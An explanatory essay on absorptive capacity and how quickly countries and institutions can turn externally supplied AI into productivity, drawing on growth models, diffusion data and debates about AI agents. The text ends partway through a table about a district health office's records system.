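# Absorptive capacity and how fast societies can integrate advanced AI supplied from outside

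## What absorptive capacity means and how AI reaches its users

Absorptive capacity is the ability of a firm, institution or country to recognise useful knowledge from outside, take it in and apply it. Economists and management scholars use the idea to explain why the same technology raises output a great deal in one place and hardly at all in another. The question is pressing for advanced artificial intelligence because a few companies in a few countries build the leading systems and everyone else receives them as finished products.

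A clinic in a poor country can open the same chatbot as a hospital in Boston on the same day. Suppose both describe a patient with a persistent fever and get the same sensible advice to run two blood tests, compare the results with last year's, and call a specialist if they have changed. The hospital has a laboratory, an electronic record and a specialist in the building, while the clinic may have no working analyser, a paper register that goes back three months, and one nurse.

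A technology yields little without its complements, which are the skills, data, management, infrastructure, finance and rules needed to use it. Laboratories, records and trained staff are examples. In *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Imam and Temple (2026) point out that the leading models can reach a country almost at once, while the complements remain local. Externally supplied AI means systems that are built and controlled by organisations outside the institution or country using them. The problem is how fast recipients can turn these systems into reliable work and higher productivity, and what happens if the systems arrive before they can.

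### How firms learn from outsiders

The term comes from research on companies. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, defined it as a firm's ability to see the value of new external information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about related matters, which can range from a shared language to recent science. They drew part of their support from psychology, citing an experiment in which students who already knew Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students for whom LISP was their first programming language.

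If learning depends on earlier learning, absorptive capacity builds on itself. A firm with some expertise in a field can add to it easily and is better at telling which new developments matter. By contrast, a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field no longer understands the signals that would persuade it to invest again, and by the time it notices, catching up has become more expensive. Cohen and Levinthal call this "lockout" and stress that every decision leading to it may have been reasonable. They deduce lockout from their theory rather than from their statistical tests, which concern what firms spend on research and development.

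Cohen and Levinthal argue that a firm can only partly make up for missing knowledge by hiring experts or consultants. Much of the necessary knowledge is specific to the firm, such as its routines, its needs and who knows what. People learn this by working there, and new technical staff take considerable time to become useful. One gifted employee is not enough either. For example, a clinic does not become good at using chatbots just because one of its doctors is. An organisation may rely on a "gatekeeper" who follows outside developments and explains them to colleagues, but the colleagues need enough background to use what they are told.

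Applying this theory to AI takes some care, because the firms that Cohen and Levinthal studied wanted to master outside knowledge well enough to innovate with it. A clinic has to learn which questions a language model handles reliably, how to check its answers, and where in the working day to use it, but not how the model works. The definition also refers to commercial ends, which a court or a school doesn't have, so its public task has to take their place. The theory does allow for differences in how much a user needs to know. Cohen and Levinthal accept that some knowledge is easier to absorb than other knowledge, and that in the extreme case, where outside knowledge demands no special expertise, a firm's own research adds nothing to its absorptive capacity. An AI system that explains itself in plain words might come close to that extreme, or might only seem to, since a fluent answer is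 easy to read but can still be hard to judge. Much of the disagreement about AI and development is over which of these is true.

### From firms to countries

The technological frontier is the set of most productive techniques in use anywhere in the world. A country behind the frontier can grow faster than the leaders by adopting techniques that already exist elsewhere, which is called catch-up growth.

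The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron gave the classic account of this advantage of backwardness in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962). He argued against the belief, which he traced to Marx, that advanced countries show backward ones their own future, and argued that latecomers industrialised at a different speed and in a different way. Fishlow's review essay *Alexander Gerschenkron* (2003) sets out the mechanism. The gap between what a country is and what it could be creates political tension, which prompts new institutions that substitute for conditions the country lacks. England industrialised with free markets as its guide. Germany was short of capital for industry and developed large banks to provide it. In Russia, which was further behind, the state took a larger and more direct role. More backward countries also relied more on borrowed technology, and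 when they did grow, they grew in a sudden spurt.

So for Gerschenkron, a missing prerequisite did not rule out development, because a country could find a substitute. Fishlow objects that the theory includes too little about the domestic interests that fight over an interventionist state, and that the many failures are marginal to it. Backwardness helps countries that find substitutes, but this leaves open what happens to those that don't.

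In *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind* (1986), the Stanford economist Moses Abramovitz begins by explaining why countries with older technology have the potential to grow faster. When a leading country replaces a twenty-year-old machine that was the best available when it was installed, it gains twenty years of technical progress. A follower's machine of the same age was already out of date when it was installed, so replacing it with the best new model brings a larger gain. The further behind a follower is, the faster it could grow, and this potential shrinks as it catches up.

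The paper is famous for Abramovitz's qualification that technological backwardness is rarely an accident. The features that kept a society's productivity low usually persist and limit how much of the jump it can make. He called these features "social capability", a term he took from Kazushi Ohkawa and Henry Rosovsky. It covers technical competence, for which years of schooling are a rough proxy, and political, commercial, industrial and financial institutions, including experience of running large enterprises. It also covers openness to new firms and the strength of the interests that resist them. Countries have the best prospects when they are "technologically backward but socially advanced".

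For evidence, Abramovitz used productivity estimates for sixteen countries to compare each country's starting level with its later growth. From 1870 to 1979 the rank correlation was −0.97, where −1 would mean that countries with lower starting levels always grew faster. The relation was much less consistent over shorter periods. The correlation was −0.92 from 1950 to 1979 but +0.48 from 1938 to 1950, when countries with higher starting levels tended to grow faster. All sixteen countries had industrialised by the time he wrote, so the figures show catch-up among countries that mostly had the social capability and cannot show directly what happens without it.

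Abramovitz admitted of social capability that "no one knows just what it means or how to measure it". Without an independent measure, the argument can become circular, because whether a country had social capability is inferred from whether it caught up. Using absorptive capacity to predict the effects of AI raises the same problem, so anyone who does so should be able to say in advance which capacities matter and how to observe them.

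Social capability can also change. In Abramovitz's account, technological opportunity "presses for change": countries alter their institutions to use a new technique and improve them with experience, so the constraint gradually loosens. The early arrival of AI could therefore help build the missing capacity.

Recent work treats the two traditions as one. In *Technology and Economic Development*, Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026) trace the idea of absorptive capacity from Gerschenkron through Abramovitz to Cohen and Levinthal. They attribute low absorptive capacity to weak education, poor management, barriers to adoption, distorted institutions, scarce credit and frontier techniques that do not suit local firms. In their model, such weaknesses create a lasting gap between a country and the frontier.

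### Six stages from capability to productivity

People who disagree about how fast AI is spreading are often measuring different things. Imam and Temple distinguish between the tasks AI could affect, adoption, intensive use and productivity. Dividing the process into six stages is more useful for following a tool from the laboratory into the clinic.

| Stage | What it means | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
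| Technical capability | Some AI system can do the task | A model gives sound advice on a written description of a case |
| Access | The user can reach that system and afford it | The clinic has electricity, a phone and a signal |
| First use | Someone tries the system on real work | A nurse asks about a fever |
| Adaptation | Someone fits the tool to local languages, data, laws and ways of working | The tool follows national treatment guidelines and the clinic's own list of drugs |
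| Intensive use | The tool has a regular part in most of the work it suits | Staff consult it for most patients and record what happened |
| Productivity gain | The same labour and capital produce more, or better, output | The clinic treats more patients correctly on the same budget |

The usual order doesn't always hold. Staff can use a tool heavily even though nobody has adapted it, which can cause problems, or a ministry can adapt a tool that nurses never use.

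Economic historians use two measures that correspond to these stages. The adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its first arrival in a country, so it covers only the early part of the table. Intensity of use is how much a country uses a technology once it has arrived, compared with advanced economies. A country can have a short adoption lag but low intensity of use.

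The most widely quoted figures on AI's spread count everyone who has used it at all in a given period. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product, based on anonymised data from Microsoft's own products, adjusted for differences in devices, internet access and population. Somebody who asked one question counts as much as somebody who works with AI all day. In the first quarter of 2026 the share was 27.5% in the Global North, broadly the richer countries, and 15.4% in the Global South. For the second quarter the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), gives Microsoft's new figures as 28.8% and 16.2%, with 18.8% for the world, and reports that the divide has widened. The gap grew from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points, though people in the North were about 1.8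 times as likely to use AI in both quarters.

In *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* (October 2026), the World Bank estimated that about 900 million people in Sub-Saharan Africa remain offline, so they have not reached the access stage. In India about 23% of formal firms report some use of AI, against 43% in the United States. The gap is wider for advanced applications, as one would expect if intensive use were harder to reach than first use, although firms' own reports of "some form of AI" are a loose measure.

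### Channels of supply in late 2026

AI reaches its users through four main channels, and these carry them to different points in the table.

Consumer apps have the widest reach. Anyone with a phone and an internet connection can open a chatbot, often for free, so people can start using them very quickly. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) counted more than 1.2 billion people who had used AI tools in under three years. But there is little adaptation beyond what each user types in or uploads, and an employer may not know that its staff are using the app.

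Paid interfaces for developers let a local company or agency connect its own software to a model that runs on the supplier's computers, usually for a fee that rises with use. A health ministry could use one to build a tool around its own guidelines and forms. Somebody local has to write the software, organise the data and find the money for this kind of adaptation, and the supplier can still change the price or retire the model.

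The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters for anyone to download. An institution such as a hospital can then run the model on its own machines, train it further on local data and keep patient records on site. Of all the channels, this one allows the deepest adaptation but requires the most hardware, power and engineers from the recipient. Sub-Saharan Africa has 18% of the world's people but, by the World Bank's count, 0.6% of its data-centre capacity. Small models that do one task on modest equipment reduce these requirements, and the World Bank expects most developing economies to gain more from adapting existing systems than from building frontier ones.

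Agreements with governments can give a whole school system or civil service access at once. Some may also fund training and adaptation, with the amount depending on the terms. With any of the four channels, intensive use and productivity gains depend mainly on what the recipient does after getting access.

### Courts, schools and agencies in rich countries

The hospital in Boston is also a recipient, unless it has built its own model. So are a county court in Germany, a secondary school in Japan and a tax office in Canada. They have electricity and bandwidth, and their staff can reach first use in an afternoon. But a court may have no rule on AI-drafted filings, nobody with time to check their citations, and case files that software cannot read. These are missing complements in the same sense as the clinic's missing analyser, even if the court can better afford to supply them.

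National wealth and proximity to the suppliers are also poor guides to use. The United States, home to several of the leading AI companies, ranked only 21st in Microsoft's second-quarter figures, with 33.0% of working-age people using AI, compared with 64.3% in Singapore. Even in Singapore, organisations seem to lag behind their workers in adapting to AI. Xinhua's *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users* (2026) reports a Microsoft survey in which 66% of the country's AI users said they were producing work they could not have produced a year earlier, while only 24% thought their leaders were clearly aligned on AI strategy, close to the worldwide figure of 26%. The survey records workers' own impressions, and Microsoft sells AI, but the results fit Cohen and Levinthal's point that an organisation's absorptive capacity is more than the sum of its members'.

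There are three competing views of what happens next. The first is that access spreads fast but productivity follows slowly, because the technology's complements take years to build. Imam and Temple call the result a "conversion gap", an unequal capacity to turn available technology into productivity. The second is that AI can do much of the absorbing itself, since a system that teaches, translates and writes software can supply some of the skill its users lack. The third is that capability without institutions does harm, because organisations that cannot check or direct the AI will pass on its errors and may lose the ability to do the work themselves.

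## The view that access spreads fast and productivity follows slowly

People who expect AI to pay off slowly may still think highly of it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, but expect its effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by progress in the systems themselves. They chart opinion by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capability and its effects. They think many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously, for example when predicting a century of progress within a few years. They want more people to take both seriously.

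Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already made the general case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the word does not play down AI's importance. They object to how both utopian and dystopian writing treat AI as something like a separate species. A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), summarises the thesis as the claim that a long causal chain separates a gain in capability from its effect on society. It argues that benefits and harms occur when somebody deploys a system, and that people and organisations can shape them at that point. The guide applies this even to AI that improves its own capabilities, arguing that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system.

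Development economists ask the narrower question of whether a technology changes countries' positions relative to each other. A technology can raise productivity everywhere and still leave the poorest countries as far behind as they were. Imam and Temple therefore distinguish a shift in the frontier, which expands what is possible, from a shift in diffusion, which changes which countries move towards the frontier. They argue that AI could shift the frontier without shifting diffusion.

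### Why the gains wait for reorganisation

Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the path from laboratory to society into stages that resemble the six stages from technical capability to productivity gain. The slides emphasize the gap between models and products, because a model's test results do not show whether a product built on it is useful.

The electric motor is the standard historical example of a technology that raised productivity long after it arrived. Imam and Temple take it from the economic historian Paul David's 1990 comparison of the dynamo and the computer. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned shafts and belts, and every machine had to stand where a belt could reach it. Owners who replaced the engine with one big motor kept the shafts, belts and layout, and gained little. The large gains came when owners gave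 machines their own motors and rearranged the floor to suit the work.

Many uses of AI so far resemble the one big motor. Suppose a clerk in a tax office uses a chatbot to write a letter in a minute instead of half an hour, but the letter still waits three weeks for a signature. The clerk saves time, but the taxpayer gets the letter hardly any sooner. To shorten the wait, someone with authority over the office has to decide which letters still need a signature.

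Reorganisation also lowers measured productivity before raising it. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve in 2021, because on a graph the line dips and then rises like a J. Imam and Temple expect it to apply to AI. Suppose a hospital assigns ten of its 200 staff for a year to clean up its records, rewrite its forms and train their colleagues for a new AI tool. That year the hospital pays 200 people but treats patients with 190, so its measured productivity falls by about 5%. The ten have built something valuable, but the accounts mostly leave it out because it is intangible. Once the tool is in regular use, the hospital treats more patients with the same payroll, and its measured productivity rises above the old level.

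The J-curve makes this view harder to test, because we would expect weak productivity figures in the years after a technology arrives whether firms were reorganising or the technology was a disappointment. Distinguishing between these explanations requires evidence of the investment itself, in hours of training, repaired records and changed procedures. A ministry that has bought licences but done none of this has no reason to expect its productivity to rise later.

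### The arithmetic of a moving frontier

How far a country trails the frontier depends on how fast it follows and how fast the frontier moves. The standard model of this comes from Nelson and Phelps (1966), *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, which observed that better-educated farmers in the United States adopted productive innovations earlier. Nelson and Phelps argued that education helps a farmer tell promising ideas from poor ones, so trying something new is less risky. A farmer who gets little from technical journals is prudent to wait until better-educated friends have succeeded with a new method. They conceded that part of the correlation might be spurious, since prosperous and progressive families could afford schooling and also favour new methods.

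They then turned the idea into an equation. Let F be productivity at the frontier, which grows at a rate g, and let A be the follower's productivity. The follower closes the distance between them at a rate c, so A grows at

c(F/A − 1).

In the original, c rises with education; more generally, it rises with absorptive capacity. A follower at half the frontier's level has F/A = 2 and grows at c, while one at two-thirds of the frontier's level grows at half of c. A country far behind grows very fast, which is Gerschenkron's advantage of backwardness in algebraic form.

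Catching up reduces the term in brackets and slows the follower down. Falling behind increases it and speeds the follower up. In the long run the follower therefore grows at g, like the frontier, and stays a fixed proportion behind. Setting c(F/A − 1) equal to g and rearranging gives

A/F = c/(c + g).

The gap can also be expressed in years. The frontier was at the follower's present level ln(1 + g/c)/g years ago.

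If a follower has c = 4% and the frontier grows at 2% a year, the steady ratio is 0.04/0.06, or 0.67, and the follower is about 20 years behind. If AI raises frontier growth to 10% and c stays the same, the ratio falls to 0.04/0.14, or 0.29, while the lag shortens to about 12.5 years. The follower uses more recent techniques than before but is poorer relative to the frontier, because 12.5 years of 10% growth multiply productivity by 3.5, while 20 years of 2% growth multiply it by 1.5.

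So the income gap could widen even though AI is reaching poor countries sooner than the telephone or the computer did. Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri found something similar for older technologies, which spread widely while their productive use remained uneven.

The follower can grow richer even as it falls further behind the frontier. If frontier growth jumps from 2% to 10%, the follower's productivity after ten years is 55% above its starting level, compared with 22% if the frontier had continued at 2%. Over the same decade the frontier's productivity grows 2.7-fold, so the follower's productivity falls from 0.67 of the frontier's to 0.38. Whether that counts as success depends on whether one cares more about what people in the poorer country can afford or about their position in the world.

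These numbers combine very fast growth at the frontier with followers who are no quicker than before, and not everyone who holds this view expects both. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about bottlenecks, those bottlenecks also slow the hospital in Boston, and productivity in the leading countries may never grow at anything like 10%, in which case the gap would widen much less.

In the model, absorptive capacity is worth more when the frontier moves faster. Raising c from 4% to 5% lifts the follower's long-run productivity by 7% if the frontier grows at 2%, and by 17% if it grows at 10%. If the frontier stood still, a higher c would bring no lasting gain, because every follower would eventually catch up. Nelson and Phelps concluded that a society may need more education relative to machinery when technology is changing quickly.

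Nelson and Phelps take c as given. Acemoglu and colleagues instead let firms decide how much to spend on adopting techniques from the frontier, and derive the country's long-run position from those decisions:

A/F = [θβπ / Γ(ρ + g)]^(1/ε).

Here θ is absorptive capacity, π is the profit from one new product, and β is the chance that the firm keeps this profit instead of losing it to expropriation or corruption. Γ is the cost of adoption effort, ρ measures how impatient households are, and ε is how strongly backwardness makes adoption easier. Faster frontier growth again lowers the ratio, but this time it does so through interest rates. In the long run the country grows as fast as the frontier, and faster growth raises interest rates, which reduces the present value of future profits. Adoption is then profitable only once the country has fallen further behind and has easier things to copy.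 With the values from Acemoglu and colleagues' diagram (ρ = 1% and ε = 1.1), a rise in g from 2% to 10% lowers the follower's relative position by about 70%, compared with 57% in the simpler model.

The formula helps in thinking about AI because it multiplies θ by β. A chatbot that teaches engineers might double θ, but if officials take half the profit from anything the engineers build, the country ends up where it was. An improvement in courts, credit or schools speeds up growth only until the country reaches its new, higher position.

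Acemoglu and colleagues also warn that developers in rich economies may design AI to save on whatever is scarce there, and that such systems could suit poorer countries badly. Tools that save specialists' time would help a hospital that employs specialists more than the clinic, which has none. The best evidence they cite that poor fit lowers productivity comes from farming. Jacob Moscona and Karthik Sastry found that countries are less likely to take up new seeds when their crop pests differ from those where the seeds were developed. They attribute up to 20% of the differences in agricultural productivity between countries to such mismatches. For the wider economy, Acemoglu and colleagues offer correlations of technology with education, management, credit and the rule of law, which they say do not establish causes.

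### When a follower falls behind for good

In the Nelson–Phelps model even the weakest follower ends up growing as fast as the frontier. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, showed that this comforting result depends on the form of the equation. In their alternative, the logistic version, the follower's productivity grows through diffusion at

c(1 − A/F).

The two versions give similar growth rates near the frontier but very different ones far from it. For a country at a tenth of the frontier's level, the Nelson–Phelps growth rate is 9c and the logistic rate is 0.9c. In the logistic version, diffusion contributes at most c, however much there is to copy. The rationale for this limit is that distance from the frontier is an obstacle, since techniques designed for an economy with many machines and skilled workers may be of little use where both are scarce.

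The follower's ratio settles at 1 − g/c if c exceeds g, and falls towards zero if c is below g. The table compares the two versions for a follower with c = 4%.

| Frontier growth (g) | Nelson–Phelps: steady ratio A/F | Nelson–Phelps: years behind | Logistic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.67 | 20 | Settles at 0.50 |
| 3% | 0.57 | 19 | Settles at 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.44 | 16 | Falls without limit, eventually halving every 69 years |
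| 10% | 0.29 | 12.5 | Falls without limit, eventually halving every 12 years |

Benhabib and Spiegel tested which version fits the record better by writing a single equation that contains both. A parameter, s, gives the Nelson–Phelps form at −1 and the logistic form at 1. The equation also allows each country some growth from its own innovation, which rises with schooling. They fitted it to growth in total factor productivity in 84 countries from 1960 to 1995. Total factor productivity is the output that measured amounts of capital and labour do not explain, and it is a rough gauge of how well a country uses both.

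Their main estimates of s were 2.3 and 3.2, depending on whether they included a constant term. Neither differed significantly from 1, and both were significantly above zero only at the lenient 10% level. When they used average schooling over the period instead of schooling in 1960, the estimate was close to 1 but too imprecise to rule out zero. The evidence therefore leans towards the logistic version but is not conclusive.

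Benhabib and Spiegel also estimated how much schooling a country needed to keep up. In 1960 the threshold was an average of 1.78 years among adults over 25. Twenty-seven countries were below it, and 22 of them fell further behind the United States over the next 35 years. Benhabib and Spiegel estimated the threshold from the same 35 years of data, so this was not a prediction, and they say that the count is not a formal test.

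By 1995 the threshold had risen to 1.95 years, but schooling had spread so widely that only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger remained below it. The threshold depends on the leader as well as the follower, and it had risen because Americans had become better educated. If AI speeds up growth at the frontier, the threshold could rise again. In the table, the follower that settles at half the frontier's level when g is 2% falls below the threshold when g is 5%, although its capacity to absorb technology is no lower. Acemoglu and colleagues sketch a similar possibility in an extension of their model, in which countries too far from the frontier absorb technology much less efficiently and the world divides into two groups.

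### How long countries stay at the bottom

Neither equation shows how fast real countries have moved. Imam and Temple measured this with 1,097 five-year transitions between 1960 and 2015, each recording a country's total factor productivity relative to the United States at the start and end of the period. They sorted countries into four states and fixed the boundaries at the 1975 quartiles, so a country can move up only by closing part of the gap, not because other countries have slipped. The lowest state covers countries below 65% of the American level.

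Of the countries in the lowest state, 88.6% were still there five years later. If 11.4% leave in each five-year period, the average wait is 5 divided by 0.114, or about 44 years. The average wait for the same transitions was 16 years for capital relative to output and 32 years for human capital, which Imam and Temple measure mainly by schooling. Countries have acquired machines and education faster than they have learned to use them well, and this is the main evidence for a conversion gap.

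Progress was also reversible. Over five years, countries in the second-highest state fell to the state just below more often (27%) than they moved up (16%). No country went from the lowest state to the highest in a single step.

Imam and Temple then split the observations for each year at the median level of human capital. The average time to leave the lowest productivity state was 79 years below the median and 28 years above it. When they used test scores instead of schooling, which were available for 69 countries, the averages were 42 and 28 years. Yet differences in the make-up of the workforce account for only a modest part of the productivity gap at any one time. Both findings fit Nelson and Phelps's argument that it is a serious mistake to treat education as just another input to production when its main effect may be on how fast a country takes up new techniques.

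Imam and Temple applied this record to AI by changing the probabilities that countries move between states and calculating the results. In the broad scenario, AI makes upward moves more likely everywhere. In the unequal scenario, the improvement goes mainly to countries that already have more human capital. They also ran a comparison without AI, in which every country moves between states with the probabilities observed in countries with more human capital.

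| Scenario | Average years to leave the lowest state | Share of countries in the lowest state after 100 years | Average years from lowest to highest state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past pattern continues | 44.0 | 48% | 242 |
| All countries move like those with more human capital | 28.7 | 26% | 177 |
| Broad AI diffusion | 28.6 | 34% | 188 |
| Unequal AI diffusion | 58.8 | 55% | 286 |

Imam and Temple chose the size of the AI effect themselves, so their figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The process is slow in these figures, with a third of countries still in the lowest state after a century even when diffusion is broad.

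The historical estimates also have limits. Imam and Temple treat schooling as a marker for things that tend to occur together, including management, finance, infrastructure and competent government. They do not claim that schooling causes countries to move up.

The contrast between 79 and 28 years is also weaker than it looks. A country at 64% of the American level needs only a small gain to cross the 65% boundary, while a country at 30% must more than double its relative productivity. When Imam and Temple controlled for exactly where countries started, the coefficient linking human capital to leaving the lowest state fell from 0.417 to 0.150. When they also controlled for income, it fell to 0.028, indistinguishable from zero.

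The evidence linking human capital to productivity growth is stronger. The estimates imply that if two countries start with the same productivity, income and capital, but one's human capital is higher by a tenth of the American level, that country gains about 2% more in relative productivity over five years. That adds up over decades, but it is much less dramatic than a difference of 51 years.

The length of the wait varies with the method. Dividing countries into thirds or fifths, or letting the quartiles move over time, gives between 28 and 37 years. Imam and Temple also report a wait of 30 years instead of 44 when they estimate the probabilities directly from ten-year changes. This figure seems inconsistent with their own check, in which no ten-year probability differs by more than 0.041 from what two five-year steps imply. Two such steps give a country in the lowest state about an 81%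 chance of being there ten years later. Lowering that by the maximum difference, to about 77%, would still mean an average wait of more than 40 years. If the calculation counted each ten-year step as five years, the right answer would be about 60. The finding that productivity moves more slowly than capital or schooling is more useful than any particular estimate of the wait.

### If the technology can teach

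The main objection is that all these estimates come from technologies that could not teach people how to use them. Early tractors in sub-Saharan Africa often stood idle for lack of credit, fuel and repairs, which the tractors could not help anyone obtain. A language model can translate the manual, suggest what is wrong with the engine and draft the loan application. AI could therefore raise c along with g, which would make past values of c a poor guide.

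The Nelson–Phelps ratio depends only on the relative size of c and g, so the effect could be large. With frontier growth of 10%, a follower whose c rose from 4% to 20% would return to 0.67 of the frontier's level. If c rose to 40%, the follower would reach 0.80 and be only about two years behind.

A forum post, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, makes a related criticism of Narayanan and Kapoor, who infer that AI belongs with past technologies because its effects arrive gradually. The effects may be gradual only at first, so a slow start would not show that AI will keep behaving like electricity.

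Imam and Temple accept that AI could work in this way, and their scenario of broad diffusion assumes it. But they reply that teaching is only part of absorption. A country has to learn about a technique, check that it works locally, adapt it and put it into practice, and AI helps it catch up only if it makes these steps sufficiently easier where capability is weakest. AI may even make judgement and coordination more valuable by making drafts and diagnoses easier to produce, which would favour organisations that already judge and coordinate well.

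They also point to the period after 1995, when the internet and global supply chains gave poor countries far more access to written knowledge. Before 1995, 13.0% of countries in the lowest productivity state left it in each five-year period, compared with 8.9% from 1995 on. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that easier access to knowledge helped countries leave the lowest state.

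The reply is stronger on implementation than on learning. Even perfect advice does not give the clinic an analyser, a budget or the authority to change a procedure. The evidence from the internet years is less convincing, because a website cannot look at a user's problem, answer follow-up questions or write the software they need. If AI does raise c, poorly staffed institutions should move from first use to regular, well-checked use faster than they did with computers, but data that end in 2015 cannot show whether they will.

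## The view that AI can do much of the absorbing itself

People who expect AI to raise c, the rate at which a follower closes its distance from the frontier, believe that AI can substitute for some of its own complements. They think poor institutions lack expertise more than anything else, and AI now supplies expertise cheaply, in local languages, on phones people already own. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, can also do the work of adoption by reading manuals, writing software, cleaning data and training staff. Institutions can then work around whatever is still scarce.

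Suppose a district health office supervises thirty clinics, including the one with the feverish patient. The clinics record each visit in a paper register, and two clerks at the office add up the totals for the ministry once a month. The office also has a medical officer and a nurse supervisor, but nobody who can program. It wants an AI records system that brings up a patient's history and warns nurses about missed follow-up visits.

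### Expertise as the scarce input

Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, makes the best-known version of this claim in his foreword to the bank's *World Development Report 2026*. He writes that AI could help extend medical, legal, educational and farming services to billions of people, "doing in a decade what might otherwise take a century". The reasoning is that AI can perform cognitive tasks that usually require human experts, and developing countries are short of experts. The shortage of radiologists, for example, is worst in poorer countries.

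The World Bank (2026) estimated that AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2% of jobs in developing economies, and that generative AI puts 4.5% at risk of automation. In high-income countries, the figures are 18.7% and 14.2%. Developing economies have 3.6 jobs that AI could make more productive for each job at risk, compared with 1.3 in high-income countries. These estimates of which jobs suit AI don't measure how many workers will have the equipment and records to use it.

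The promise of a decade instead of a century also depends on governments quickly improving electricity supply, internet access, skills and institutions. In its main messages, the World Bank warns that without the right complements, AI's effect on productivity and growth will be slow to appear. People who expect slow productivity gains would agree, and would add that gaps in these areas take decades to close. The World Bank mostly agrees with them about what AI needs, but is more hopeful about how soon governments can provide it.

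Expertise may also not be the scarcest resource needed to use AI. According to the World Bank, governments in developing countries name skills and connectivity as the main obstacles to using AI in front-line services, and data as the main obstacle in back offices. Businesses most often lack information and finance. AI could supply the skills and information, but not the connectivity or finance.

A defender could answer that such lists understate the importance of expertise, because an organisation also relies on skilled people to get everything else. A good technician keeps the solar panels working, and a good administrator applies for the money to buy them. An office with expert advice on maintenance and funding might gradually acquire the rest. This seems plausible for things the office can buy or repair itself, but less so for a power line or a change in the law, which other people decide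 on.

### Advice over ordinary phones

The claim about supply is more believable for AI than it would have been for earlier software, because AI can reach people through cheap channels. The World Bank expects AI to deliver knowledge by text message and voice call, and points out that developers can build small models that run offline on almost any hardware. This matters because many more people in developing countries own a mobile phone than a smartphone.

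Even so, mobile phone ownership remains limited in low-income countries. Nearly a third of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity, and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet access. A model that runs offline works without an internet connection, but the device still needs electricity to charge.

The quality of AI advice also varies by place. A few languages dominate the training data, and AI answers questions about public services better in English-speaking countries, even after allowing for income. The help may therefore be weakest where people have the fewest alternatives. Better coverage of local languages would narrow this gap, but a model would still lack information about what a particular clinic has in stock. One medical AI used in Nigeria, trained on data from rich countries, recommended more laboratory tests than made sense there.

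The health office could fix that problem for all thirty clinics at once by giving the system a list of the tests each one can run. An agent could draft the list by messaging the nurses. But someone first has to notice that the advice assumes a laboratory, and a nurse who has always worked without one may conclude that the advice is right and the clinic is inadequate.

The World Bank's examples also often involve a different kind of AI. The Bank attributes most of the visible gains in public services to predictive AI, which estimates something specific, such as next month's rain or whether a scan shows disease. It recommends predictive AI in back offices over generative AI at the front line. A rainfall model can supply expertise that a district lacks, but it can't write the district's software or train its staff. The gains so far are therefore better evidence that AI can supply expertise than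 that it can manage its own adoption.

### Agents as new recruits

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that if AI were good enough, adoption would happen largely on its own. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, called blaming the slow spread of technology through the economy "cope for missing capabilities", a comforting excuse.

Patel argued that companies would adopt AI workers with human abilities faster than they hire people. Employers hire all the time, even though good applicants are hard to tell from bad ones and mistakes are expensive. An AI worker could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and draw on what other copies had learned. The employer would also know what it was getting, because each copy would come from a model it had already vetted. Yet AI companies' revenues were about one ten-thousandth of what Patel thought firms would pay for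 such workers. Patel concluded that the models still lacked something important, above all the ability to learn a particular job by doing it.

If this view is right, slow uptake in 2025 was due more to abilities that AI lacked than to the organisations using it. Past adoption lags would then be a poor guide to how fast adoption will be once AI has those abilities.

In December 2025, Patel estimated that AI with fully human-like abilities was a decade or two away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. But Patel's view of current systems has hardly changed. Eleven days later, Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, said that AI was still worse than humans at almost everything. Patel said it could solve Millennium Prize problems,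 which are among the most famous in mathematics, but "it can't be my video editor".

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, disagrees with Patel about what causes the delay. In February 2026, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said that diffusion "is very real" and that the models' limitations were not the only cause. Adoption was not slow, since Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. But he said that a single programmer can start using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, straight away, while a large company has to get it past its lawyers and security staff, justify the cost and plan how thousands of developers will use it. Large companies adopt it many months later than start-ups do. Amodei's account of this delay is more convincing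 because he has a strong commercial interest in faster adoption.

Patel's comparison also leaves out some of what an employer gets from a human hire. A new doctor can hold a licence, sign a prescription, be fired for negligence and walk to the patient's bed. Patel quotes the writer Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled immigrants manage to join an economy immediately. Many do, but even a very good foreign surgeon usually needs a local licence before operating. And a Boston surgeon who moved to a clinic with no operating theatre could not use most of their skill.

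### What an agent could do for the health office

Agents could still do a great deal. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei describes "powerful AI" as having every interface a remote worker has, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. The table applies that standard to the records system.

| Step | What an agent could do | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
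| Choosing a supplier | Compare products and draft the contract | Commit the budget and sign |
| Fitting the system to local rules | Read national guidelines, translate forms and write the link to the ministry's software | Approve the new forms as the official record |
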